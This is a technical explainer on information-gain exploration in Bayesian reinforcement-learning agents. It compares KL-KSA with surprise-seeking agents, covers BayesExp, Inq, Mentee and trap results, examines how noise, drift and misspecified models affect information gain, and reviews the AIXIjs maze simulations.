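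Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi arrived at the divergence of posterior from prior through research on human attention, and named it Bayesian surprise. Their example was television snow. To put numbers to it, suppose a viewer gives "snow" a probability of 0.01 and "a programme" 0.99, and each snowy frame is 100 times more probable under "snow". The first frame raises the probability of snow to about 0.50, a Bayesian surprise of 2.35 bits. The second raises it to 0.99, a surprise of 0.91 bits, and the third yields only 0.013 bits. Every frame still carries as much Shannon information as the first, but the snow has become boring because the viewer's beliefs have almost stopped changing.

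### What Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. They focused on the class of all stochastic computable environments, with weights based on Solomonoff's prior.

A reward-seeking Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. Its beliefs about untaken actions can stay wrong forever because nothing tests them. An information-seeking agent has a reason to take an action when its hypotheses disagree about the result, so they can keep disagreeing only about actions from which it expects to gain almost no information.

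The proof that Cohen and colleagues give for their own agent shows how a small remaining gain forces accurate predictions. Call the true environment μ. The expected gain is a sum of terms that are never negative, one of which is w(μ) · KL(μ‖ξ), so that term can't exceed the whole. The squared error in any predicted probability is at most KL(μ‖ξ). Combining the two gives:

(error in a predicted probability)² ≤ expected gain / w(μ)

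If the agent assigns a weight of 0.01 to the true hypothesis and its best available plan has an expected gain of one millionth of a bit, then its predictions about any plan of that length are off by at most 0.01.

This argument would fail if the weight on the truth could shrink towards zero, but Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability one, it doesn't. Under the true environment, the expected value of 1/w(μ) after the next percept equals its current value. Since 1/w(μ) is also positive, it converges to a finite limit with probability one, which keeps w(μ) away from zero. In the microphone example, with the bell in the box, 1/w starts at 2. It falls to 1.11 after a ring and rises to 10 after silence, so its expected value, 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10, is still 2.

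The drops in entropy from step to step add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, and the entropy of the weights can't fall below zero. The agent's total expected gain over its life is therefore at most the entropy of its prior. In the 6 × 6 maze of random walls, that limit is 36 bits, and looking at a random tile repeatedly doesn't raise it.

The bound helps only if the prior has finite entropy. With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy can be infinite even though the weights add up to one. The usual weight for a computable environment is 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and those weights have infinite entropy. Cohen and colleagues make the entropy finite by using 2^(−K(1+ε)) for some small positive ε, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

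The bound is also an average over the agent's own beliefs. To get a bound for the true environment, the proof divides by the prior weight on that environment. If 2³⁶ mazes share the weight equally, this multiplies the bound by about 70 billion. The result still shows that exploration eventually dies out, but it gives no useful estimate of when. In a deterministic maze, though, the agent can't gain more than 36 bits.

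All of these results assume that the true environment is in the class with a positive weight, that the agent updates by Bayes' rule without error, and that its planner finds the plan with the highest expected gain. An agent that considers every computable environment can't meet the last two conditions on a real computer. The closest available result is a theorem in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program can produce successive guesses that settle on a nearly optimal policy, though nobody can tell when they have settled. The theorem also covers the entropy-seeking agent, so by this standard an agent that ignores noise is no harder to compute than one that seeks it.

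### Using information gain to explore for reward

An agent that pursues reward can still use information gain to decide when to explore. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, alternates between pursuing reward as AIXI does and exploring as KL-KSA does. At each decision it computes the highest information gain it could expect from any plan. If this gain exceeds a threshold ε, which shrinks over time, the agent follows the most informative plan for a full effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the total discounted weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, that is 459 steps. If the gain does not exceed the threshold, the agent takes one step towards reward and checks again.

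BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all stochastic computable environments, meaning that the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward, averaged over its life so far, shrinks to zero. The agent exploits only when little information remains to be gained, so its beliefs about the alternatives are nearly right whenever it relies on them. The fraction of time it spends exploring also shrinks to zero, because the information is finite. The guarantee requires an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time itself. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but some slower forms don't.

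The design would fail with Shannon's measure. If the agent could reach a random tile, its best exploratory plan would always be worth at least 3 bits per look. That value would never fall below the threshold, so the agent would never return to collecting reward.

Weak optimality allows BayesExp to perform badly at times, as long as those times become rare. Cohen, Catt and Hutter wanted a stronger guarantee, under which the gap from optimal performance shrinks to zero with probability one. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can achieve this across all computable environments. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) avoids this limit by exploring at random, so its probability of exploring can fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often.

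Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the plan that maximizes the expected information gain over m steps. At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition is the smaller of two numbers:

probability = min { 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · expected gain of the expedition }

The constant η sets how strongly the agent responds to information. The first number caps the probability of each expedition so that the probabilities never add up to more than one. The cap is 1/2 for a one-step expedition, 1/12 at each step of a two-step one and 1/36 at each step of a three-step one. The agent doesn't commit to an expedition in advance, so it completes a three-step one only by drawing it three times in a row, which happens at most once in 46,656 attempts. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because the value of an agent that locked itself into long expeditions would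 repeatedly fall sharply.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded, meaning that it doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. They suspect that the result fails without this condition. The full version of Inq is not computable, and they show that no computable policy could have the same guarantee over the same class of environments.

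They also tested an approximate version in grid mazes with one reward dispenser, which paid out with probability 0.75, and averaged the results over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq again matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. The dispenser was the only source of randomness, and exploring such a maze well mostly means visiting new tiles. The tests therefore support information gain as a guide to exploration but provide little evidence about its resistance to noise.

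Information gain has a drawback for an agent seeking reward because it counts all facts equally. A sealed wing of the maze with 36 unknown tiles and no dispenser is worth 36 bits, though nothing in it can affect the reward. An agent that ignores noise can therefore still waste a lot of time learning facts that don't affect the reward. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposes a different quantity that accounts for the reward structure, and shows that it gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality.

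### Traps

For KL-KSA, a trap is a place where the agent can't learn any more. If every hypothesis predicts the same percepts there whatever the agent does, all later information gains are zero. The planner accounts for those lost gains, so the agent avoids known traps while anything remains to be learned elsewhere.

An agent that seeks information gain may still enter a suspected trap. Suppose a door is equally likely to be safe or to shut the agent in forever, and 10 bits of information remain elsewhere. Without discounting, going through the door first is worth 6 bits on average: 1 bit for finding out whether it is safe, plus a 50% chance of getting the other 10. Going through it last is worth 11. The agent waits only because going in early could lose it the other 10 bits. Once it has them, going through is worth 1 bit and staying outside is worth nothing, so it goes through.

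Reward-seekers with asymptotic guarantees are in a worse position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

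The proof relies on implausible hypotheses. Suppose the agent has jumped off a certain ledge nine times and then stops for good. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but grants maximal reward forever after the tenth jump. An agent that never jumps again would stay short of the optimum in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to jump again, and the same argument applies after each jump. In general, it must try every course of action infinitely often, wherever it keeps getting the opportunity. If one course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches zero with further attempts. For weakly optimal agents such as BayesExp, the slightly weaker conclusion is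 that either the destructive event happens or the agent no longer has regular access to it.

This doesn't contradict the result for KL-KSA, because the two agents value the future differently. When KL-KSA evaluates a trap, it counts the loss of everything it could still have learned. Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best any policy could do from its present position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal. Borrowing KL-KSA's exploration doesn't make an agent as cautious as KL-KSA. For instance, Inq's one-step expeditions count only the information in the next percept, so a suspicious door is worth 1 bit regardless of how much learning would be lost behind it.

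One could avoid the theorem by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. They also built an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. As with Inq, the probability of exploring depends on the expected information gain, but Mentee also learns about the mentor's policy. They prove that this probability falls to zero and that Mentee's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, provided its horizon is bounded.

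In a 10 × 10 maze where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred on about 7% of its steps. Mentee is protected only while exploring, so it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an unvisited tile are wrong.

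## When noise still yields information gain

KL-KSA gains no information from a random source if all its hypotheses agree on the source's probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can rarely rely on such agreement, because it may not know the noise distribution, the distribution may change, or all its hypotheses may be false. In each case a random source can have positive information gain, sometimes indefinitely. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the agent is learning something true.

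### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent considers every value equally likely. Its mixture gives heads a probability of one half, so the first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent knew the bias, the entropy would be lower, averaging 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits, over all possible biases, because any bias other than one half makes the flip more predictable. The expected information gain from the first flip is the difference, about 0.279 bits.

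The gain shrinks as the agent's estimate improves. After n flips, the variance of its belief about the bias p is about p(1 − p)/n. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins whose biases differ by a small amount d is about d²/(2p(1 − p)) nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Substituting the variance for d² cancels p(1 − p) and leaves 1/(2n) nats, or about 0.72/n bits. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time therefore eventually gives the same gain per flip as a fair coin, although its flips have much less entropy.

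In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) derived the same 1/n decline for coin flips and for noisy measurements of a fixed quantity. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows more generally that when an agent explores a fixed but unknown system, its expected information gain at any stage is no larger than the average gain up to that stage.

The total gain from the coin nevertheless has no upper limit, because each doubling of the number of flips adds half a bit. The total is about 2.7 bits after 100 flips, 6.0 after 10,000 and 9.4 after a million. The earlier result that the total gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior still holds, because a uniform belief over a continuum of biases has infinite entropy. With only two possible biases, as with the bent coin, the total never exceeds 1 bit.

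The agent is really learning here, since each flip improves its estimate of a true quantity. But after 10,000 flips of a fair coin, it is refining the third decimal place of that estimate. It would need about 10²² flips to gain 36 bits, the amount of information in the 6 × 6 maze of random walls.

### Sources with many symbols

A source with K symbols has K − 1 unknown probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. Once n is much larger than K, the expected gain from each look is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. The table compares the coin with a screen that shows one of 256 symbols, assuming the agent starts with a uniform belief over all possible sets of probabilities.

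| Looks already taken | Gain from the next coin flip | Gain from the next of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 100 | 0.0070 bits | 0.45 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.000072 bits | 0.018 bits |

The mixture gives the first symbol an entropy of 8 bits, but only 0.61 of them are information about the source. Giving the screen more possible symbols barely changes the information gained from the first look, which never exceeds 0.61 bits under a uniform belief, but it makes the gain from later looks decline more slowly. Over 10,000 looks, the 256-symbol screen yields roughly 630 bits, compared with 6 for the coin.

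A rich source of this kind can delay the agent for a long time. Suppose the room also has a drawer that holds a bell with probability 1/1000 and otherwise holds a stone. Opening it has an expected gain of 0.0114 bits. An agent that discounts the future takes the larger gains first, so it would look at the screen about 15,700 times before opening the drawer. It would still open the drawer eventually, whereas Shannon-KSA never would. If the agent ran for only 10,000 steps, it would stop before opening the drawer.

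How long an agent keeps gaining information from noise depends heavily on the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a screen has 10,000 black-or-white pixels. If the agent believes that all pixels share one unknown probability of being white, each frame is like 10,000 flips of the same coin. The first frame yields 6.0 bits, the second 0.5, and the hundred-and-first about 0.007. If the agent allows each pixel its own probability, the first frame yields about 2,790 bits, the hundred-and-first still yields 70, and even after 10,000 frames the next one yields 0.72. The second agent is learning true facts about the same screen, but almost none of them are worth knowing.

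In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi modelled human gaze by applying a family of simple models to small patches of video, and a shower of randomly coloured pixels soon stopped producing surprise. Agents with large neural networks have far more unknown parameters and may never see the same noise twice, so noise may keep yielding information gain for longer.

The decline with repeated looks also connects information gain to visit-count bonuses, a much simpler method that rewards an agent less each time it revisits a situation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work showing that these bonuses amount to the information gain of an agent that keeps a statistical model of its observations.

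### A source that drifts

The 1/n decline requires the source to stay the same. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), which compares many intrinsic rewards, calls maximizing information gain optimal specifically "for a stationary setting". If the source keeps changing, old observations lose their value and there is always more to learn.

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, analyses a model that separates the two kinds of variation. A hidden level moves by a small random amount at every step, and an observer sees it only through a noisy reading. Piray calls the movement volatility and the noise in the readings stochasticity. Write v for the variance of each movement and s for the variance of the noise. If Σ is the variance of the observer's belief about the level just before a reading, then the reading's information gain is

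gain = ½ · log₂(1 + Σ/s).

Each reading reduces the observer's uncertainty, and each movement of the hidden level adds v back. The two effects eventually balance, at Σ = ½(v + √(v² + 4vs)). From then on every reading has the same gain:

| Drift v | Noise s | Settled variance Σ | Gain per reading, for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.69 bits |
| 1 | 100 | 10.5 | 0.072 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.072 bits |
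| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0072 bits |

In the first two rows, a hundredfold increase in noise makes the observer about six times as uncertain about the level but cuts the gain to about a tenth. An agent that seeks uncertainty would prefer the noisier source, while one that seeks information gain would avoid it.

For slow drift, the gain is close to 0.72 · √(v/s) bits. When v is one ten-thousandth of s, this equals the gain from a fixed coin after 100 flips, but it never falls further. The gain also grows while the agent is away. With v = 0.01 and s = 1, a reading taken after 100 steps away yields about 0.53 bits, compared with 0.072 bits when the agent observes at every step, so the agent has a reason to come back.

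These gains are endless only if the agent treats the current level as what it is trying to learn. KL-KSA assigns weights to whole environments, and a level that drifts in this way and is measured with this much noise can be a single stochastic environment. If that is the agent's only hypothesis, its information gain is zero however much the level moves. If instead each possible path of the level is a separate hypothesis, the gain never stops, and the prior has infinite entropy. Both choices are mathematically valid. With paths as hypotheses, the agent learns real facts that soon go out of date, which is useful if the level is a patient's temperature but not if it is the brightness of a broken television.

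Piray's main results concern an agent that wants reward. In his model, each option is called an arm, and the reward from choosing it is its noisy reading. An arm's exploration bonus is the extra value it has because trying it may guide later choices. To define the bonus, he uses a choice between continuing with one arm and retiring permanently on a fixed salary. The bonus is the salary at which the agent is indifferent, minus the arm's expected reward. He proves that, for a given level of current uncertainty, the optimal bonus never rises with stochasticity and never falls with volatility.

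Anyone who has clean readings can make them noisy by adding random numbers, so an agent with the cleaner arm can imitate every strategy available with the noisier one. The noisier arm therefore can't have a higher bonus. Drift spreads out what the agent might believe after the next reading. More spread is never worse for the agent because it is free to quit, so it can act on a favourable result and retire on a bad one.

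Piray simulated four arms that differed mainly in noise and measured how much reward each strategy lost relative to an agent that could see the hidden levels, averaged over 1,000 runs of 200 steps. A strategy that never explored lost 84.5. Thompson sampling lost 104.8, and a rule that adds a bonus proportional to the agent's uncertainty lost 100.1. Both explored the noisy arms more than was useful. Piray's own rule, which accounts for the cause of the uncertainty, lost 74.0.

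The theorems assume that the level drifts as a Gaussian random walk, and Piray leaves sudden changes as an open question. Because the theorems concern the value of exploring for reward rather than KL-KSA, they are only indirect evidence for how information gain behaves.

### A source that only looks random

Suppose the screen with eight symbols runs on a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The agent knows the program but not the seed, which is 128 bits long. Each possible seed is a hypothesis that fully determines the sequence, so information gain equals Shannon surprise. The agent expects to gain 3 bits from each look at the screen, three times what it expects from opening the box.

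KL-KSA would therefore watch the screen before opening the box. After about 43 looks it has nearly all of the 128 bits, and a few more looks rule out the last wrong seeds. Watching is worthwhile because the agent can then predict every symbol, at which point the gain drops to zero.

No real agent could do this by testing seeds, because trying them all would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. A good generator is also designed to have no feasible shortcut. An agent that has to run on a computer would more likely use the hypothesis that every symbol has a probability of 1/8 whatever came before. It then gains no information from the screen and opens the box immediately. The hypothesis is false, but the agent couldn't run any predictor that would do better.

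Itti and Baldi list limited computing resources as a source of uncertainty, alongside intrinsic randomness and missing information. Uncertainty about a pseudorandom generator's seed is usually classed as epistemic, because an ideal reasoner could infer the seed from more data, but for an agent with too little computing power to do so, it might as well be aleatoric.

A universal model class would solve the problem in principle. Solomonoff induction, which uses a weighted mixture of all programs, converges to correct predictions for any computable source, but it is itself incomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that it is incomputable with an argument that also applies to ordinary agents. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of zeros and ones that defeats it. The next symbol is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability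 above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore gives each symbol that arrives a probability of at most one half, and gives the first t symbols together a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ.

If the predictor is a Bayesian mixture whose model class contains this sequence with weight w, it must give the first t symbols a probability of at least w. But it gives them at most 2⁻ᵗ, which is smaller than w for large t, so the sequence can't be in the class. A simple program can produce the sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. Every computable Bayesian agent therefore has some deterministic source that it cannot learn. Whether a source is unlearnable noise depends on the agent's model class and computing power, as well as on the source.

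### When no hypothesis is true

The proofs about KL-KSA assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Suppose instead that a coin is fair, but the agent believes it lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with equal weight on each.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "70%" by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Since the coin is fair, this lead goes up or down by one with equal probability (a symmetric random walk). It is certain to keep returning to zero, although the waits can be very long.

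The next flip has an expected gain of 0.119 bits whenever the lead is zero, 0.100 bits at a lead of one, 0.063 at two and about 0.0001 at ten. The agent becomes nearly certain that the coin favours heads, loses that certainty over a run of tails, and then has to settle the same question again. Averaged over many runs, its expected gains from 10,000 flips add up to about 45 bits, although answering the question "30% or 70%?" yields only 1 bit.

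This is a defect, because the agent learns nothing by going back and forth between two equally wrong answers. It happens because the expected gain is calculated with the mixture's probabilities, which no longer predict the coin reasonably well. The two ways of scoring a percept agree in expectation when the model is right, but here they give different results. If the agent scores each flip by the drop in entropy, the scores can never add up to more than the 1 bit of entropy it started with. If it scores each flip by the divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones, every change in belief counts as positive and the total grows without limit. An agent that collects its reward after each flip would therefore be safer with the entropy score.

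Adding the hypothesis "50%" fixes the problem. Each flip then adds an average of 0.126 bits of evidence for the truth over either other hypothesis, so after 100 flips the 50% hypothesis is far more probable than the others and the information gain disappears. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) shows that when the truth is among the hypotheses, the weight on it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its starting value. This limits how far the agent can be misled. If the weight starts at one half, there is a 99% chance that it never falls below 0.005.

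A wrong model class can also make the gain vanish too early. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the agent gradually settles on "70%". It then expects to learn nothing more, though its predictions are still wrong by ten percentage points. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) works through a similar pair of hypotheses, 20% and 80%. With a true value of 60%, belief concentrates on 80%, but needs considerably more data to start doing so than if 80% were true. When the truth is equally far from both hypotheses, the agent can still become strongly convinced of one of them. Baldi gives a similar warning about his own measure, that an observer who is no longer surprised by the data doesn't necessarily have a good model.

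An observer that mistakes noise for drift calculates an endless gain from a fixed source. In Piray's model, the observer's uncertainty depends on the values of v and s that it assumes, not on the readings. An observer that assumes v = 0.01 and s = 1 will calculate a gain of 0.072 bits per reading forever, even if the level never moves. Piray simulated agents that had to infer the two values from their observations. One version could not adjust its estimate of the noise, so it attributed the extra variation to drift. It explored the noisier arms 2.6 times as often as the agent that could estimate both values.

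### True but irrelevant facts

Better inference would not change anything for the coin of unknown bias or the 256-symbol screen, because the agent's beliefs are already correct and each look improves them. The problem is that information gain counts all facts equally. Baldi acknowledges that his measure does not capture the relevance of data either.

An agent that also has a reward can restrict what counts as information. In *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), the information gain of an action is the mutual information between its outcome and the identity of the best action. If the symbols on the screen are unrelated to which action is best, looking at them has zero gain from the start, even though the agent doesn't know their probabilities. The drawer has a positive gain only if finding a bell would change what the agent should do. In Piray's simulation, when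 the arms differed mainly in noise, a version of this method that instead used information about each arm's current level lost 87.5, slightly more than the strategy that never explored.

A pure knowledge-seeker has no best action to learn about, so its designer can make noise uninformative to it only by choosing the model class. For example, the designer can build in the belief that every symbol on the screen has a fixed probability of 1/256. The agent then gains no information from the screen and opens the drawer straight away, but if one symbol actually appears half the time, the agent will never discover this.

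## Simulations with exact Bayesian agents

Besides their proofs, Orseau and colleagues report various toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as expected. The most detailed comparison of KL-KSA with Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA comes from AIXIjs, the browser software that Aslanides wrote for his 2016 thesis. As far as he knew, nobody had compared agents of this family in non-trivial settings before.

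### The maze and the two models

The maze is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and is the same in every run. The agent starts in the top left corner, and a single reward dispenser sits in an out-of-the-way corner. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stands still. The percept consists of a reward and four bits that show which neighbouring tiles are walls. The dispenser gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 and otherwise looks exactly like an empty tile. This is the only source of randomness in the standard maze. The size of the reward doesn't matter to a knowledge-seeking agent, which treats it as just another percept.

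Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the percentage of reachable tiles that it had visited. He gave the agents one of two models:

- In the **location model**, the agent knows the maze, knows that there is exactly one dispenser and knows that it pays 75% of the time. It is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. Four visits to a tile without a payout make the agent more than 99% sure that the dispenser is elsewhere, and a single payout rules out every other tile.
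- In the **tile-by-tile model**, which he calls the Dirichlet model after the distribution it uses, the agent keeps a separate record for every tile. It has to discover the walls as it goes. It gives an open tile a payout probability of 1/2 before the first visit and 1/(n + 2) after n visits without a payout. Finding a dispenser tells it nothing about the other tiles.

The agent's beliefs are exact in both the location model and the tile-by-tile model, but Aslanides found that computing the entropy of the full set of beliefs took too much computation in the tile-by-tile model. KL-KSA instead uses the entropy of the tiles' payout probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. This substitute can differ a lot from the real quantity. If 50 tiles each have a payout probability of 1/2, a first visit to one of them lowers the substitute by about 0.0016 bits on average, while the exact information gain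 is 0.279 bits, the same as for the first flip of a coin of unknown bias. The agent's choices depend on how tiles compare with each other, so the smaller scale may not affect them, but the KL-KSA in these runs is similar, not identical, to the one in the proofs.

A second shortcut applies to both models. To halve the computing time, the planner scores each simulated step by minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs after the step, and leaves out the entropy before it. Aslanides argues that this doesn't affect which action the agent chooses, since the agent's present entropy is the same for every plan. That is right for a one-step plan, but over six steps the planner adds up six such scores, so information from the first step counts six times and information from the last step counts once. The agent therefore favors early information more than its definition requires, though known noise still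 doesn't raise a plan's score.

### A noisy tile beside the start

In a test he called "hooked on noise", Aslanides put a tile that emits uniformly random percepts next to the agent's starting position. He gave it so many possible percepts that each was less probable than anything the agent could expect to see by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA watched the tile and didn't explore. Their curves in his plot coincide so closely that one hides the other. KL-KSA explored the maze normally.

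A little noise is enough to trap the two surprise-seekers. The table gives the expected utility of a single step in the location model when the dispenser could still be on any of 50 tiles. It also includes a noisy tile with only eight symbols for comparison.

| Next percept | Shannon-KSA | Square-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited tile, 50 locations possible | 0.11 bits | −0.97 | 0.10 bits |
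| Tile with eight known random symbols | 3 bits | −0.125 | 0 bits |
| Dispenser, once found | 0.81 bits | −0.625 | 0 bits |
| Any other tile, once the dispenser is found | 0 bits | −1 | 0 bits |

Finding the dispenser among 50 tiles yields 5.6 bits in total, and Shannon-KSA gets that much from two looks at the eight-symbol tile. Even a tile that flipped a fair coin would give it more bits than a step into the maze.

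The test was designed to be as hard as possible for the surprise-seeking agents and quite easy for KL-KSA. The noisy tile was next to the start, so it was within the planner's six-step horizon from the first decision. Had it been beyond that horizon, the agents would have found it only while exploring. KL-KSA also started with the tile's probabilities, so it had nothing to learn about the noise. The result therefore confirms the theorem in a case where its conditions hold, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to unfamiliar noise.

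### How much of the maze each agent explored

In the standard maze, without the noisy tile, Aslanides reports these percentages of reachable tiles visited after 200 steps, as the mean over 50 runs plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Agent | Tile-by-tile model | Location model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8 ± 0.93 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Square-KSA | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

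In the location model, all three agents search for the dispenser in much the same way, because before the first payout nearly all of their surprise comes from not knowing where it is. Their behavior differs once they find it. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stay on the dispenser for the rest of the run, because it is then the only unpredictable thing left in the maze for them. Their average exploration levels off after about 150 steps. The dispenser is an ordinary part of the maze rather than a deliberate trap, but its random payouts, which occur with probability 3/4, are enough to keep these two agents there.

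At the same moment, KL-KSA has learned everything in its model. Every action now has an expected gain of zero, so the planner breaks ties at random and the agent wanders. It sometimes reaches unvisited tiles this way, and Aslanides attributes KL-KSA's 11-point lead at least partly to this. The lead is also not very secure, because with 50 runs and such large spreads, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points.

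The spreads are large because the score depends heavily on when the agent happens to find the dispenser. An agent that finds it early stops exploring with most of the maze unseen, while one that finds it last has already been everywhere. The dispenser also gives no reward on a quarter of visits, so an agent can step on it and move on. A low score isn't really a failure for KL-KSA, because the score counts tiles, and once the agent knows where the dispenser is, it has nothing left to learn from the remaining tiles.

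The tile-by-tile model gives a clearer comparison. Unvisited tiles remain uncertain after the agent finds the dispenser, so KL-KSA still has a reason to explore. After 100 steps it had covered more than 90% of the maze on average, and its final lead over Square-KSA is about ten times the standard error. Aslanides and colleagues show a longer run in which the agent found the dispenser within 36 steps, was still exploring the maze at step 172, and had seen over 90% of it by step 440. By then it was also gaining a little information from tiles it had already visited, by refining its estimates of their payout probabilities.

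This is also the closest the experiments come to testing noise with an unknown distribution. In the tile-by-tile model, the agent isn't told that the dispenser gives a reward 75% of the time, so each visit yields some information about those odds. KL-KSA still left the dispenser and finished the maze. That fits how quickly information gain declines for a source with two outcomes, though a source with hundreds of symbols would have been a much harder test.

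Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA also explore more in this model because of the payout probabilities. An unvisited open tile has a payout probability of 1/2 and an entropy of 1 bit. Its entropy falls to 0.92 bits after one visit without a payout, 0.81 after two and 0.72 after three, while the dispenser's settles at 0.81. New tiles are therefore more attractive than the dispenser, but an empty tile becomes less attractive than the dispenser after its third visit. As the agent revisits the corridors around it, the dispenser becomes the best nearby place to stand, and the remaining unvisited tiles get further away.

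### Why Shannon-KSA fell behind Square-KSA

This account doesn't explain the 14-point gap between Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA. When a percept has two possible outcomes, both measures depend only on how close the odds are to even, so the two agents would rank any two tiles the same way. Unseen walls add more outcomes and could make the rankings differ somewhat, but Aslanides suspects that the planner caused the gap.

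At every step, the planner simulates 600 futures, each six steps long. It draws the percepts from the agent's model and also updates the agent's beliefs inside each simulation, so that a plan gets credit for what it would teach. Then it resets everything and takes the action with the best average result. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. To avoid wasting simulations on poor plans, the planner decides which action to try next by computing a score for each one:

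score(a) = V(a) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √( ln T / T(a) )

V(a) is the average total utility of the simulations that took action a, m is the number of steps, and α and β are the lowest and highest utility possible in one step. T is the number of simulations so far, and T(a) is the number that took a. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the planner has seldom tried. C sets the balance between them.

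The formula requires the range of the utility, β − α. For Square-KSA the range is 1, because the utility always lies between −1 and 0. For KL-KSA, Aslanides uses the entropy of the prior, which is 5.6 bits for 50 equally likely locations. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so he had to choose one arbitrarily. If the limit is too low, a single very improbable percept in a simulation can produce a value far above the intended maximum, and the planner keeps returning to that plan. If it is too high, real differences between plans shrink to almost nothing. He chose 1,000 bits, which only a percept with a probability below about 10⁻³⁰¹ could exceed, and accepted the risk that this was too high.

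That risk is considerable. Six steps on the dispenser earn a Shannon-KSA agent about 4.9 bits, which the formula divides by 6,000 to get 0.0008. When the 600 simulations are spread evenly over five actions, the second term is about 0.23 with C = 1, and a difference of 0.0008 would shift only about one simulation in 120. For Square-KSA, the difference between six steps on the dispenser and six on a fully predictable tile is 0.375, which is enough to steer the search. Shannon-KSA's planner therefore samples almost at random from 15,625 possible sequences of six actions. It can still find a surprising tile next to the agent, but it will mostly miss a good tile at the end of a corridor.

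A separate test of the planner supports this. Dividing the utility by a range that is a hundred times too wide has the same effect as multiplying C by a hundred. Aslanides tested several values of C on a fully informed reward-seeking agent, which could choose between a reward of 4 at every step and a reward of 1,000 for completing a six-step circuit. The agent completed the circuit reliably with C between 0.05 and 0.5, but only some of the time with C at 1, 5 or 10.

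The explanation is incomplete. Aslanides calls the limit "quite possibly" the cause and leaves open how to scale an unbounded utility in a principled way. In the location model, Shannon-KSA explored as much as Square-KSA despite the same limit. One difference is that the search there ends as soon as the agent finds the dispenser, whereas in the tile-by-tile model the agent has to keep planning routes to distant tiles, which is where a weak planner would perform worst. The gap between the two surprise-seekers is probably due to this planner and shouldn't count as evidence that Square's measure resists noise better than Shannon's.

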